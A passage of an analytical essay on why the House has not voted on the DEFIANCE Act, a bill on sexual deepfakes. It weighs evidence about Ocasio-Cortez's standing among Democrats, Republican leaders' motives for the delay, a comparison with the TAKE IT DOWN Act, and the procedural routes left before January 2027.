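### Why the Senate vote doesn't track her standing

The main difficulty for The Independent's argument is that the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act both before and after Ocasio-Cortez's reported rise in standing among House Democrats. The Senate first passed it on 23 July 2024, less than five months before House Democrats rejected her for the Oversight post by 131 votes to 84. It passed the bill again when, by Garcia's account, her standing was much higher. The bill's success in the Senate is therefore poor evidence of whether her influence changed in between.

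The Republican-led Senate is also separate from the House Democratic caucus, and no one votes in both. When the Senate considered S. 1837 in January 2026, the senators most likely to object were Republicans, who had no obvious reason to care how House Democrats felt about Ocasio-Cortez. If anything, growing influence within her own party would have given them a reason to object.

The bill's second passage in the Senate doesn't clearly show that Ocasio-Cortez's influence among Democrats had grown. Republican control of the chamber arguably made passage harder than the first time, but the bill could pass because Republicans didn't object. Her standing with Democrats would have helped most with the senators who needed the least persuading.

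Durbin chose to praise Ocasio-Cortez when he could have left her name out, which is some evidence that senior Democrats saw her as an asset. But he had already quoted her at length in June 2024, six months before the caucus turned her down, so his praise isn't a sign that her influence grew.

The sponsors recruited House cosponsors mostly in pairs, one from each party, so the modest number of Democrats who signed on may only mean that the sponsors ran short of Republicans. The bill therefore provides almost no evidence of her position in the caucus, and the claim that her influence among Democrats has grown has to rest on her other gains.

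### The Oversight contest

The Oversight Committee investigates the executive branch. Its ranking member, the senior Democrat when Republicans hold the majority, gets regular television coverage for opposing a Republican president. Jamie Raskin of Maryland gave up the post in December 2024 to seek the same post on the Judiciary Committee. Ocasio-Cortez, then 35, ran to succeed him against Gerry Connolly of Virginia, who was 74.

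The Steering and Policy Committee, a panel of party leaders and their colleagues, first recommended Connolly over Ocasio-Cortez by 34 votes to 27. According to Bloomberg Government's *Connolly Defeats Ocasio-Cortez for Top House Oversight Job* (2024), he benefited from his seniority and from Pelosi's support. The full caucus chose him the next day. That vote was by secret ballot, according to Common Dreams' *'Tried My Best,' AOC Says After Losing Bid for Top Oversight Role* (2024). Members could therefore go against their leaders without being identified, which makes the vote about the best measure of Ocasio-Cortez's standing that exists.

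In December 2020, the House Democratic Steering Committee voted to give a seat on Energy and Commerce to Kathleen Rice, a more moderate New Yorker, rather than to Ocasio-Cortez.

| Date | Body | What she wanted | Votes for her | Votes for her opponent | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Steering Committee | A seat on Energy and Commerce | 13 | 46 | 22% |
| 16 December 2024 | Steering Committee | Top Democrat on Oversight | 27 | 34 | 44% |
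| 17 December 2024 | Full caucus | Top Democrat on Oversight | 84 | 131 | 39% |

Her share of the Steering Committee vote doubled in four years, even though she sought a more senior position in 2024. The committee had different members and she faced a different opponent, but a shift of that size is hard to dismiss. It is probably the best evidence that her standing in the caucus grew, and it came more than a year before the Senate vote that The Independent wrote about.

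Garcia wrote that Ocasio-Cortez had faced "significant opposition from Democratic leadership", and Pelosi's role supports his claim. But Ocasio-Cortez did slightly worse among ordinary members than on the leaders' panel, so her difficulty went well beyond the leadership. The Washington Times (2024) explained the drop differently, saying that the panel's recommendation gave Connolly momentum after some people had expected her to win.

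*Democrats pick Gerry Connolly for House Oversight post, rebuffing Ocasio-Cortez bid* (2024), an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times, includes one explanation for why 131 Democrats voted against her. It came from Annie Kuster of New Hampshire, who chaired a coalition of moderate Democrats. Kuster said some of the coalition's members from swing districts worried that Ocasio-Cortez had backed primary challengers to sitting Democrats. Ocasio-Cortez promised that week to stop, but apparently too late. Kuster also said colleagues were hesitant about members who had served only "a couple of terms."

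Connolly's explanation was that the caucus wanted experience, trust and "a record of productivity". He had sat on the committee for 16 years and was the highest-scoring House Democrat of 2021–23 in the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Highlights from the New 117th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*. Members who cared about passing bills had a legitimate reason to prefer him.

Ocasio-Cortez's age alone does not explain her loss. The Los Angeles Times noted that other younger Democrats won top committee posts that week over more senior members. Angie Craig of Minnesota beat two candidates with more seniority.

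The next contest for the post suggests that seniority alone does not explain her defeat. Connolly died of cancer in May 2025, and the post came open again. Ocasio-Cortez did not run, saying that the caucus's attitude to seniority had not changed enough. The Texas Tribune (2025) named four contenders, two in their forties and two in their seventies. Robert Garcia of California won. He was 47 and in his second term, and had served fewer terms than she had. Either she had misjudged how fast her colleagues were changing, or they were more willing to promote a newcomer who had not worried the moderates.

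### The Energy and Commerce seat

Ocasio-Cortez joined Energy and Commerce early in 2025, soon after losing the Oversight contest. Energy and Commerce handles health care, energy and much technology policy, and many members want a seat on it. Garcia suggested that with this seat Ocasio-Cortez "might have won the long-term war".

A sceptic could call the seat a consolation prize that let the leaders make peace with her and her supporters while conceding little. Membership normally requires giving up other committees, so she left Oversight. She joined as an ordinary member, with no power to decide what the committee does. The seat doesn't directly help the DEFIANCE Act, since the House bill is in the Judiciary Committee.

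Still, the same panel had refused her this seat in 2020 by more than three to one, and leaders don't usually offer consolation prizes to people they can safely ignore. Garcia's point is well supported here, and the seat is better evidence of her standing in the caucus than any Senate bill could be.

### Elections and money

According to Garcia, Ocasio-Cortez's endorsement "played a major role" in Mamdani's victory in the 2025 mayoral primary. She endorsed him less than three weeks before the vote, when he was already former governor Andrew Cuomo's closest rival. Her support probably showed voters on the left which of several candidates to unite behind, and it may have reassured people who barely knew him. It is unclear how many votes it changed. A popular politician who endorses a rising candidate will often look influential afterwards, whether or not the endorsement mattered.

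The same caution applies to Mamdani, though he took more risks. In June 2026 he backed three candidates in Democratic House primaries against opponents with establishment support, and all three won. *Mamdani proves his power in New York House races* (Bedayn, Beaumont and Lodhi, 2026) reported that two of them beat sitting members of Congress, Adriano Espaillat and Dan Goldman. In the third race, for Nydia Velázquez's open seat, Claire Valdez beat the candidate Velázquez had endorsed.

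News organisations credited the mayor for the primary results. CBS News did so in its headline, *Mayor Zohran Mamdani flexes influence in New York City's congressional primaries* (2026), and Lacy (2026), in *Socialists Are Setting the Agenda in New York City*, described him as leading the city's left. Eighteen months earlier, most reporters would surely have called Ocasio-Cortez its leader. But a week of headlines isn't enough to establish who leads a movement, and an ally's success doesn't have to weaken her. Later that week, Quarshie (2026), in *AOC's 2028 options grow after socialist wins in New York*, treated the results as good news for her.

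The primary wins may help her less inside the House than elsewhere. The three districts are so Democratic that the primaries effectively decided who will represent them, so she gains three likely allies. But she fell 24 votes short of a majority in the Oversight contest, and colleagues who feared challengers from the left in 2024 have since seen two incumbents lose to such challengers. They could hold those losses against her, even though Mamdani chose the candidates.

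Her fundraising for moderates should have the opposite effect. Garcia wrote that Ocasio-Cortez now sends appeals for campaigns such as Abigail Spanberger's for governor of Virginia and Mary Peltola's for the Senate in Alaska. After the 2020 election, Spanberger told House Democrats that the party must never use the word "socialism" again. It is a real change for a moderate like her to welcome money raised by a democratic socialist, and such help might calm the swing-district members Kuster described.

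The article gives no sums, though, so it can't show whether the money mattered to either campaign. In *Centrist Democrats shun AOC, putting 2028 presidential run in doubt*, Concha (2026) argued in September that swing-state candidates were keeping their distance from her. His piece is an opinion column in the conservative Washington Examiner, and he has no wish to see her succeed, so it should carry little weight by itself. But it is compatible with Garcia's account, since a moderate in a close race may want her to email her donors but not want to appear with her.

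Ocasio-Cortez also toured the country with Senator Bernie Sanders to campaign for midterm candidates, according to *Is There a Left Candidate for President?* (Lacy, 2026). Lauren Hitt, her former spokesperson, told Lacy that Ocasio-Cortez had made "a lot of good investments in the midterms" and had helped build up a group of younger progressives. Hitt now advises moderates too, but she is hardly a neutral judge of her former employer.

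### Praise and the party's message

Harris praised Ocasio-Cortez in *107 Days*, her memoir of the 2024 presidential campaign. Garcia cited this as a sign that people beyond the party's left now recognise Ocasio-Cortez's skill. The praise is fair evidence of that, but of little else. Harris has no vote in the House caucus, and praising a colleague in a memoir requires no sacrifice. By November 2026 Lacy was also naming Harris among possible candidates for 2028, and a candidate who wants progressive votes has good reason to praise Ocasio-Cortez, whom many progressives would prefer.

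The example about the party's message is small but more concrete. In January 2026, after an immigration agent killed Renee Good, Ocasio-Cortez told The Independent that "the cuts to your health care are what's paying for this". She was connecting the immigration crackdown to health care, an issue on which Democrats generally do better with voters. Garcia reported that by the next day the Democratic National Committee, the party's central organisation, had shared her answer from its official X account.

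One post shows that the party's staff thought her wording useful, but showing that she shapes what Democrats say would take more evidence, such as a count of candidates who began making the same connection after she did. Her main theme on the midterm tour, fighting oligarchy, had a wider reach. Lacy wrote that momentum from democratic socialists' primary wins had also animated campaigns across the party's ideological spectrum. But Sanders was campaigning against oligarchy long before Ocasio-Cortez entered Congress, and Mamdani won with a version of that message, so she can claim only part of the credit. Her influence is still probably greatest on what Democrats say, because she needs nobody's permission to speak and reporters quote her whatever office she holds.

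### Polls and the 2028 elections

The later polls are good for her, with some qualifications. In a July 2026 University of New Hampshire poll on possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028, Ocasio-Cortez had 22% and Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary, had 21%. Headlines such as Scripps News' *New Hampshire presidential poll puts Ocasio-Cortez ahead of Buttigieg among 2028 hopefuls* (2026) were accurate, but a one-point lead is well within the sampling error of an ordinary state poll. Wheeler quoted her as saying that "polls are polls".

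Ocasio-Cortez's trend in the polls is more informative than her lead. She had 14% in the university's October 2025 poll and 15% in February 2026, according to *Ocasio-Cortez leading potential 2028 Democratic presidential nominees in New Hampshire survey* (Suter, 2026). In between, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in January, and nine days later she held a widely covered press conference with Paris Hilton. Her rise came between February and July, a period that included the socialist victories in New York. Buttigieg hardly moved across the three polls, from 19% to 20% to 21%. Three polls can't establish a cause, but these give no sign that the bill made her more popular with Democrats.

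A Honan Strategy Group poll published around the start of December found that likely Democratic primary voters in New York preferred Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to Senator Chuck Schumer by 52% to 26%. Only 9% chose her in a presidential primary. Rahmanan (2026), in *Chuck Schumer's farewell Is AOC's moment of reckoning*, took the difference as a sign that voters' affection for her depends on the office. That may be partly right, but almost anyone would have less support in a presidential field, which is likely to be crowded, than in a two-way race against an unpopular 76-year-old leader.

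On 6 December 2026, days after Senate Democrats had elected him to a last term as their leader, Schumer announced that he would not run again in 2028. Two Democratic senators praised Ocasio-Cortez on television the same day. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said he would like to see her run for the seat, and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts said she "can get things done", according to Curran (2026), in *Democratic senators talk up AOC to replace retiring Chuck Schumer*.

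Van Hollen's encouragement is less generous than it looks, because Lacy lists him among the Democrats preparing to run for president, and a Senate campaign would remove Ocasio-Cortez as a potential rival. Warren's comment is better evidence because she has worked with Ocasio-Cortez for years. She cited their work on private equity and a large childcare bill they are preparing. In the remarks Curran quoted, neither senator mentioned the DEFIANCE Act, the only one of Ocasio-Cortez's bills whose companion the Senate had passed.

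ABC News' *Schumer's exit sparks Senate succession battle as AOC and others weigh bids* (2026) called Ocasio-Cortez the front-runner if she enters the Senate race. Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman from upstate New York with allies among both moderates and progressives, said he was "seriously considering" running. The Senate is clearly the safer choice for Ocasio-Cortez, since a failed presidential campaign would be a bigger setback. Boris Heersink, a political scientist at Fordham University, said in Stanton's *AOC's Best Path to Progressive Power May Not Be the Presidency* (2026) that she might be the favourite for both the nomination and the seat, which she could then hold for decades.

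Ocasio-Cortez had not decided on her next move by early December. In November she said she would be "deliberating this privately" and would probably share nothing for a while, according to Political Wire's *AOC Plans to Keep Progressives Waiting* (2026). On 7 December, Political Wire's *AOC Still Undecided on Her Next Move* (2026) quoted a Politico report that people close to her still described her as undecided. One ally told Politico that the Democrats' midterm victories had made her think again about running for president.

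## Why the House has not voted

The House has not voted on the DEFIANCE Act because Speaker Mike Johnson has not scheduled a vote. His reasons are in dispute. People working on the bill say Republican leaders don't want to give Ocasio-Cortez a victory, which is probably part of the explanation. But those people want the bill to pass, and no Republican leader has publicly confirmed their account. Johnson and his colleagues also let the first version lapse in 2024, when she was a much less likely presidential candidate.

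### Who could schedule a vote

Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, chairs the House Judiciary Committee, which has had H.R. 3562 since Ocasio-Cortez introduced it on 21 May 2025. He has no formal control over S. 1837, the version the Senate passed, because it is at the House desk. Johnson does not need Jordan's permission to let a member call it up under suspension of the rules or to have the Rules Committee set terms for a debate.

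Speakers still usually wait for the committee chair to act. Chairs expect leaders to consult them, and a committee's approval reassures other members that somebody has checked the text. The House passed the Senate's TAKE IT DOWN Act in April 2025, after the Energy and Commerce Committee had approved the House companion. Laurel Lee, the DEFIANCE Act's lead Republican in the House, expected the same sequence in January 2026. Mollenkamp quoted her hoping for action in the Judiciary Committee "and then on to the floor". Jordan can therefore informally block the bill for as long as Johnson defers to him.

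Ocasio-Cortez blamed Jordan in July 2026, telling The Independent, "I think we just gotta ask Jim Jordan." That is fair for her own bill, but it understates the responsibility of Johnson, who could bring the Senate's bill to a vote. By the end of the month she was appealing to Johnson by name.

Johnson has also pointed to the committee, telling reporters on 21 July that he supported the legislation but was unsure of its status there, according to Wheeler. That could explain a delay to H.R. 3562, but not to S. 1837, which is not in committee.

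Johnson had given a similar answer in an unrelated dispute over the 2025 defence bill. Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, wanted a provision added. Johnson said he supported it but the committees had handled the matter. Stefanik insisted that he could demand its inclusion. Punchbowl News noted that a late change could unravel the whole package, but that congressional leaders do sometimes override committee agreements to include a policy. Because Johnson can choose whether to defer to a committee, he shares responsibility with Jordan for the lack of a vote.

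### What Politico reported

In the 23 July 2026 edition of Politico's Playbook newsletter, four people "working closely on the legislation" said Republican leaders were blocking the bill to avoid giving Ocasio-Cortez a major legislative victory, according to Raw Story. One said it was a shame that the bill wasn't law "because they are unwilling to give AOC a win". Another said that, to stop one member from passing a bill, Congress was depriving many people of a chance to put their lives right.

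In his report, Will Steakin connected this to the 2028 election. He wrote that the bill would look "splashy" on a presidential résumé and would strengthen Ocasio-Cortez's reputation as a Democrat who is tough on big technology companies. She told Playbook the same week that she was "not ruling out" running.

Jordan told Politico that his committee had no action planned. He called the bill a "very important piece of legislation" and said "We're talking to Laurel about it", but gave no timetable. Lee complained about the delay and said the reported motive should not prevent a vote. Neither Jordan nor Johnson addressed the accusation in the remarks that Raw Story and Wheeler quoted.

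Raw Story, a left-leaning site, and Wheeler, who wrote for the conservative Daily Wire, quoted Politico's unnamed sources in the same words. The quotations are therefore probably accurate, but this doesn't make the claim more likely to be true, because both were repeating Politico's report.

How much weight the four sources deserve depends on how they knew. People who keep asking the leadership for a vote are well placed to hear why they aren't getting one. They also have a reason to embarrass Republican leaders into acting, and attributing the delay to a petty motive would do that better than attributing it to a crowded calendar. The published quotations don't show whether any of the four heard a leader give this reason or guessed it after months of friendly talk without a date for a vote. They also don't show whether any of the four works for a Republican. A Republican aide's account would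 be more credible because it would hurt the aide's own party.

Ocasio-Cortez gave a similar account on *The Majority Report* a week later. According to DeFrank, she said people on her team had heard this about bipartisan bills: "This can't move because it has her name on it." Her account may not be independent confirmation, because her aides could be among Politico's four sources. She did not name the bills or the people who had said this. The bills she described had passed committee unanimously, which the DEFIANCE Act has not done in the House.

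Ocasio-Cortez added that her bills had been held back "under both party leaderships". In her view, the political establishment has an incentive to keep her from winning because it wants a popular movement to look ineffective. A Democrat gains little by accusing her own party's leaders, which makes the claim somewhat more credible. But Democrats last controlled the House in 2022, so if their leaders also held back her bills, her presidential prospects can't be the whole explanation.

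Lee's reply is probably the best evidence on the record. She treated the reported motive as a real obstacle, though she had more reason than anyone else quoted to defend her party's leaders and could have said that the bill was simply waiting its turn. She didn't say, however, that a leader had told her about the motive.

### Five explanations compared

Outsiders cannot observe Republican leaders' motives directly. But each explanation for the delay implies something about what those leaders would say or do, and much of what they say and do is public.

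| Explanation | What would follow if it were right | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders want to deny Ocasio-Cortez credit | They praise the bill, name no defect and set no date | All of this happened, but they also let the 2024 version lapse |
| Ordinary committee delay | The House bill sits in committee like most others | It did, but the Senate's bill doesn't need the committee |
| The revolt over the SAVE America Act | The bill moves once the House is working again | The House resumed passing major bills in July, but not this one |
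| Deference to Elon Musk or technology companies | Companies oppose the bill, and leaders also block stricter ones | OpenAI and Microsoft endorsed it, and leaders had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| Objections to the text | Somebody names a defect or proposes an amendment | No current member is on record as opposed |

The revolt is the easiest explanation to check. The SAVE America Act, backed by President Trump, would require voters to show a photo ID and documented proof of citizenship. Some House Republicans, angry that it had stalled in the Senate, refused to let other business proceed without it. On 30 June they helped defeat a "rule", the resolution that sets the terms for debating a bill, and so blocked the annual defence bill. One of the holdouts was Anna Paulina Luna, a cosponsor of the DEFIANCE Act. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Johnson called the holdouts' decisions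 "irrational" and that the leadership then cancelled votes and sent members home early for the holiday.

Trouble continued after the break, when Johnson had to withdraw a veterans' bill on 16 July because some members objected to cuts in disability payments for tinnitus and sleep apnoea (Green, 2026, *House GOP leadership pulls VA bill amid House floor turmoil*). But on 22 July the House passed the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 (MS NOW, 2026, *Democrats turn annual defense bill into a vote on Trump’s Iran war*). A week later, Rep. McClellan, a Virginia Democrat, complained in a newsletter that Republicans had "jammed through a series of bills" before the August recess (Office of Rep. McClellan, 2026). The leadership also won an important procedural vote on 1 September with unexpected help from two centrist Democrats (Axios, 2026, *House Democrats left reeling after shock defections*).

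The revolt might account for no more than a few lost weeks in June and July. It began more than five months after the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, and the House was passing contested bills again the day before Politico published its report but still didn't vote on the act. A bill that comes up under suspension of the rules also doesn't need the kind of resolution that the rebels were defeating.

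Ordinary delay is a good explanation for why the House did not vote on H.R. 3562 between May 2025 and January 2026. It is a weaker one for the period after the Senate passed S. 1837, because the House could then have completed that bill's passage with one vote. Still, bills often fail after passing the Senate, so neglect is common at this stage too.

The bills that got through in July suggest that the leaders were choosing Republican priorities in an election year, and a bill led by a Democrat wasn't one of them, whatever its merits. Of the bills that got through, McClellan's newsletter mentioned money for the war in Iran and what she called Trump's "voter suppression agenda".

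There is less evidence of objections to the text. Semblen found no member of either chamber on record against the bill as of 2 December, and the only critic it lists is Senator Cynthia Lummis, who objected to the earlier version in 2024. Some Judiciary Committee Republicans may privately dislike creating new lawsuits or worry about free speech. Jordan's remark that he was talking to Lee would fit a negotiation over the wording. But Lee said in January that the First Amendment work was done, and her complaint in July was about the delay.

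By a rough calculation, a shortage of votes doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. In July, 428 members voted on the defence bill, including 211 Democrats. With the same turnout, the DEFIANCE Act would need 286 votes to pass under suspension, which requires a two-thirds majority. If every Democrat supported it, it would need 75 Republicans, and 26 have already cosponsored it. Finding another 49 shouldn't be hard for a bill that the Speaker and the committee chair both praise, unless the leaders know of opposition that hasn't become public.

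Deference to Musk is harder to rule out. His chatbot Grok caused the scandal that preceded the Senate vote, and he had just promised to support Republicans in the midterms, so Johnson had a reason to avoid a debate that would have been partly about Grok. There is no direct evidence that this influenced Johnson. The wider technology industry doesn't seem to be the obstacle. While the bill was before the House, OpenAI became the first AI company to endorse it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement Of DEFIANCE Act*. Microsoft is also listed as a supporter, but Meta, Google and Musk's companies are not.

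The remaining explanation is that House leaders want to deny Ocasio-Cortez credit. This fits their behaviour since January better than the other explanations do, because they say the bill is good and don't ask for changes, yet don't schedule a vote. The main problem with this explanation is that they treated the first version much the same way in 2024. Partisan dislike of her could have mattered then too, but a five-month wait in an election year is easy to explain without it.

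House leaders could also pass the bill without Ocasio-Cortez's name on it. They could take up Durbin's S. 1837, let Lee manage the debate and invite Trump to hold a signing ceremony. They may think the public would credit her anyway, and they would have some reason to, since The Independent credited her with a Senate bill that Durbin had introduced.

I think reluctance to help Ocasio-Cortez and ordinary neglect both contributed. A Speaker has far more bills than time, so each one needs somebody with influence to push for it. Lee has pushed for this one, but she is only one member. The bill could probably stall without her leaders deciding to kill it, as long as they saw too little benefit in choosing it. Ocasio-Cortez's name made that benefit smaller.

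### Why the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed

The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anti-AI Deepfake Porn Bill Heads to Trump’s Desk With House Vote* (2025). Johnson was also Speaker then, and the bill dealt with the same abuse as the DEFIANCE Act. Its final vote came 74 days after the Senate passed it, whereas by 2 December 2026 the DEFIANCE Act had waited 323 days since its own Senate passage.

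This is good evidence against two of the explanations. Republican leaders evidently don't object to legislating about sexual deepfakes. They also don't always protect technology companies, since the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rule requires more of platforms than anything in the DEFIANCE Act.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's passage is weak evidence that Ocasio-Cortez's name has held back the DEFIANCE Act, because the bills also differ in other ways. Ted Cruz, a Republican, sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the Senate and chaired the committee that handled it there. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counts its passage among his victories in a review of his record. Another Republican, María Elvira Salazar of Florida, sponsored the House companion. The DEFIANCE Act has a Democratic sponsor in each chamber, so House leaders might have been slow to take it up even if someone less famous had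 led it.

White House support mattered at least as much. Melania Trump campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and Donald Trump signalled his support in an address to Congress in March 2025. House Republicans who voted for it were doing what their own president had asked. Trump has made no comparable public appeal for the DEFIANCE Act. If he did, Johnson would have a strong reason to hold a vote and some protection from Republicans who didn't want Ocasio-Cortez to benefit.

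The bills also went to different House committees. Energy and Commerce approved the TAKE IT DOWN Act 49 to 1, three weeks before the floor vote. The DEFIANCE Act went to Jordan's committee, which has not acted on it. And Congress considered the TAKE IT DOWN Act early in a new term, when leaders had more time and the next election was eighteen months away.

Supporters of the DEFIANCE Act expected the earlier law to help them. The day after Trump signed it, Axios (2025) reported that advocates saw their bill as on a "gliding path". The law may instead have hurt the bill in the House. A member who had just voted to make publishing these images a crime could tell voters that Congress had dealt with deepfakes, and a right to sue may have seemed less urgent.

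The TAKE IT DOWN Act can show that a Republican sponsor, support from a president's family and a willing committee are together enough to get a vote, but not which of them the DEFIANCE Act most needs. A fairer comparison would be a bill that differed from the DEFIANCE Act only in its House sponsor, but no such bill exists.

### The push in November 2026

Supporters tried again on 17 November, two weeks after the midterm elections, when Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol and appeared outside it with Ocasio-Cortez. "The laws aren't protecting us," she said, according to CBS News.

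Hilton also met Johnson that day and said as she left his office that their discussion of the bill had gone very well, according to *Paris Hilton Meets with House Speaker Mike Johnson* (2026), from the celebrity news site TMZ. TMZ gave only her side. Ocasio-Cortez had described her own talks with Johnson in similar terms ten months earlier, and no vote followed. A friendly meeting with him is therefore weak evidence that he will act, though this one did put the request to the person who could grant it.

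Fight for the Future ran a campaign that connected callers to their representatives' offices. The group wrote on the campaign page that "the only thing blocking it from becoming law" was whether Johnson would bring the bill to the floor before Congress adjourned. The group was right to hold Johnson responsible for the lack of a vote, but the House would still have to pass the bill and Trump would have to sign it.

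Before the election, Johnson could deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory by delaying the bill for as long as Republicans held the House. Democrats then won the next House, which meant they could pass a new version with her as its sponsor in 2027, closer to the presidential election. A Republican who cared only about limiting her credit might do better to pass Durbin's bill in December, when Lee would share it. But a party about to lose its majority often devotes its last weeks to spending deadlines and its own priorities. On 2 December, S. 1837 was still at the desk.

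### The routes left before January

The bill lapses when the Congress ends on 3 January 2027, but members usually leave before Christmas, so the practical deadline is earlier. If the House passes the bill, Trump will have ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Normally it would become law if he did neither, but if Congress adjourns during that time, the bill dies unless he signs it. This is called a pocket veto.

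A vote on S. 1837 under suspension of the rules is the simplest route, because a two-thirds majority would send the Senate's text directly to Trump. The House used this procedure for the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The vote depends on Johnson's willingness to schedule it, so supporters directed nearly all of their effort in November at him.

Members could try to force a vote with a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures. Scholtes, Wu and Hill reported that by late 2025 members had succeeded with discharge petitions five times in Johnson's two years as Speaker, more than in the previous thirty years combined. The best known forced a vote on releasing government files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Among the DEFIANCE Act's Republican cosponsors, Luna gathered enough signatures in 2025 for a petition on proxy voting by new parents, and Nancy Mace signed the Epstein petition.

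The number of signatures looks achievable. If all 211 Democrats who voted on the defence bill signed, only seven Republicans would need to join them. But signing a petition against one's own Speaker is much harder than cosponsoring a bill, so the 26 cosponsors would not necessarily all sign.

Time and procedure are bigger problems. A petition takes a bill away from a committee, so the natural target is H.R. 3562 rather than the Senate's bill. If the House passed H.R. 3562, the Senate would have to pass it too, and one senator could delay it past the deadline. The rules also require a wait of seven legislative days (days on which the House meets) after the last signature. A petition begun in the spring might have worked, if only by putting pressure on Johnson, but it is probably too late to start one in December.

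Supporters could also attach the text to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill or a government funding bill. Ocasio-Cortez's name would then not appear on the law, which might suit leaders who don't want to give her a win. But negotiators normally exclude extra provisions unless the senior Republican and Democrat on the relevant committee in each chamber agree, an arrangement known as "Four Corners". In Stefanik's case, Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the top Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, blocked her provision by himself.

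For the DEFIANCE Act, the four would be Jordan and Raskin in the House and Chuck Grassley and Durbin in the Senate. Durbin sponsors the bill, and Grassley's name was on the substitute text that Durbin offered in 2024. Raskin has no evident reason to block a bill that his party supports. Jordan's agreement would probably be the hardest to get, so "Ask Jim Jordan" is a better answer on this route than on any other.

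Congressional leaders tried this approach with the TAKE IT DOWN Act in December 2024, when they included it in a large spending package. After Musk and Trump attacked the package, the leaders replaced it with a much shorter one that omitted the deepfake provisions. Both chambers passed the bill separately within four months of the new Congress beginning, so a bill with powerful backers can still pass after missing a year-end deadline.

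### Prospects in the next House

Democrats won an estimated 83-seat majority in November, according to an NBC News projection cited in Raw Story's *'Oh my God!' AOC astounded as GOP signals it's learned nothing* (2026). Neither Johnson nor Jordan will control what the House votes on after 3 January. Raskin is the obvious candidate to chair the Judiciary Committee, and a Democratic Speaker would have much less reason to worry about giving Ocasio-Cortez a success.

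A reintroduced bill would have a good chance in a Democratic House. Democrats could pass it by a simple majority even if most Republicans withdrew their support, and the sponsors already have a text that the Senate has accepted. The bill would still have to compete for time with the new majority's other priorities, and it would need approval from a committee or a Speaker willing to skip that step. Ocasio-Cortez's claim that Democratic leaders also held back her bills would then be easier to check, because Republican hostility couldn't be the reason if the bill stalled again under a Speaker from her own party.

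Passing the bill in the Senate could be harder than it was in January 2026. Durbin and Graham, who led the bill there, will both be gone, and a single objection would again stop quick passage. Republican senators who let Durbin's bill through during the Grok scandal might treat it differently if it came from a Democratic House as Ocasio-Cortez's achievement. Trump would also have to decide whether to sign it, possibly while she was campaigning to succeed him.
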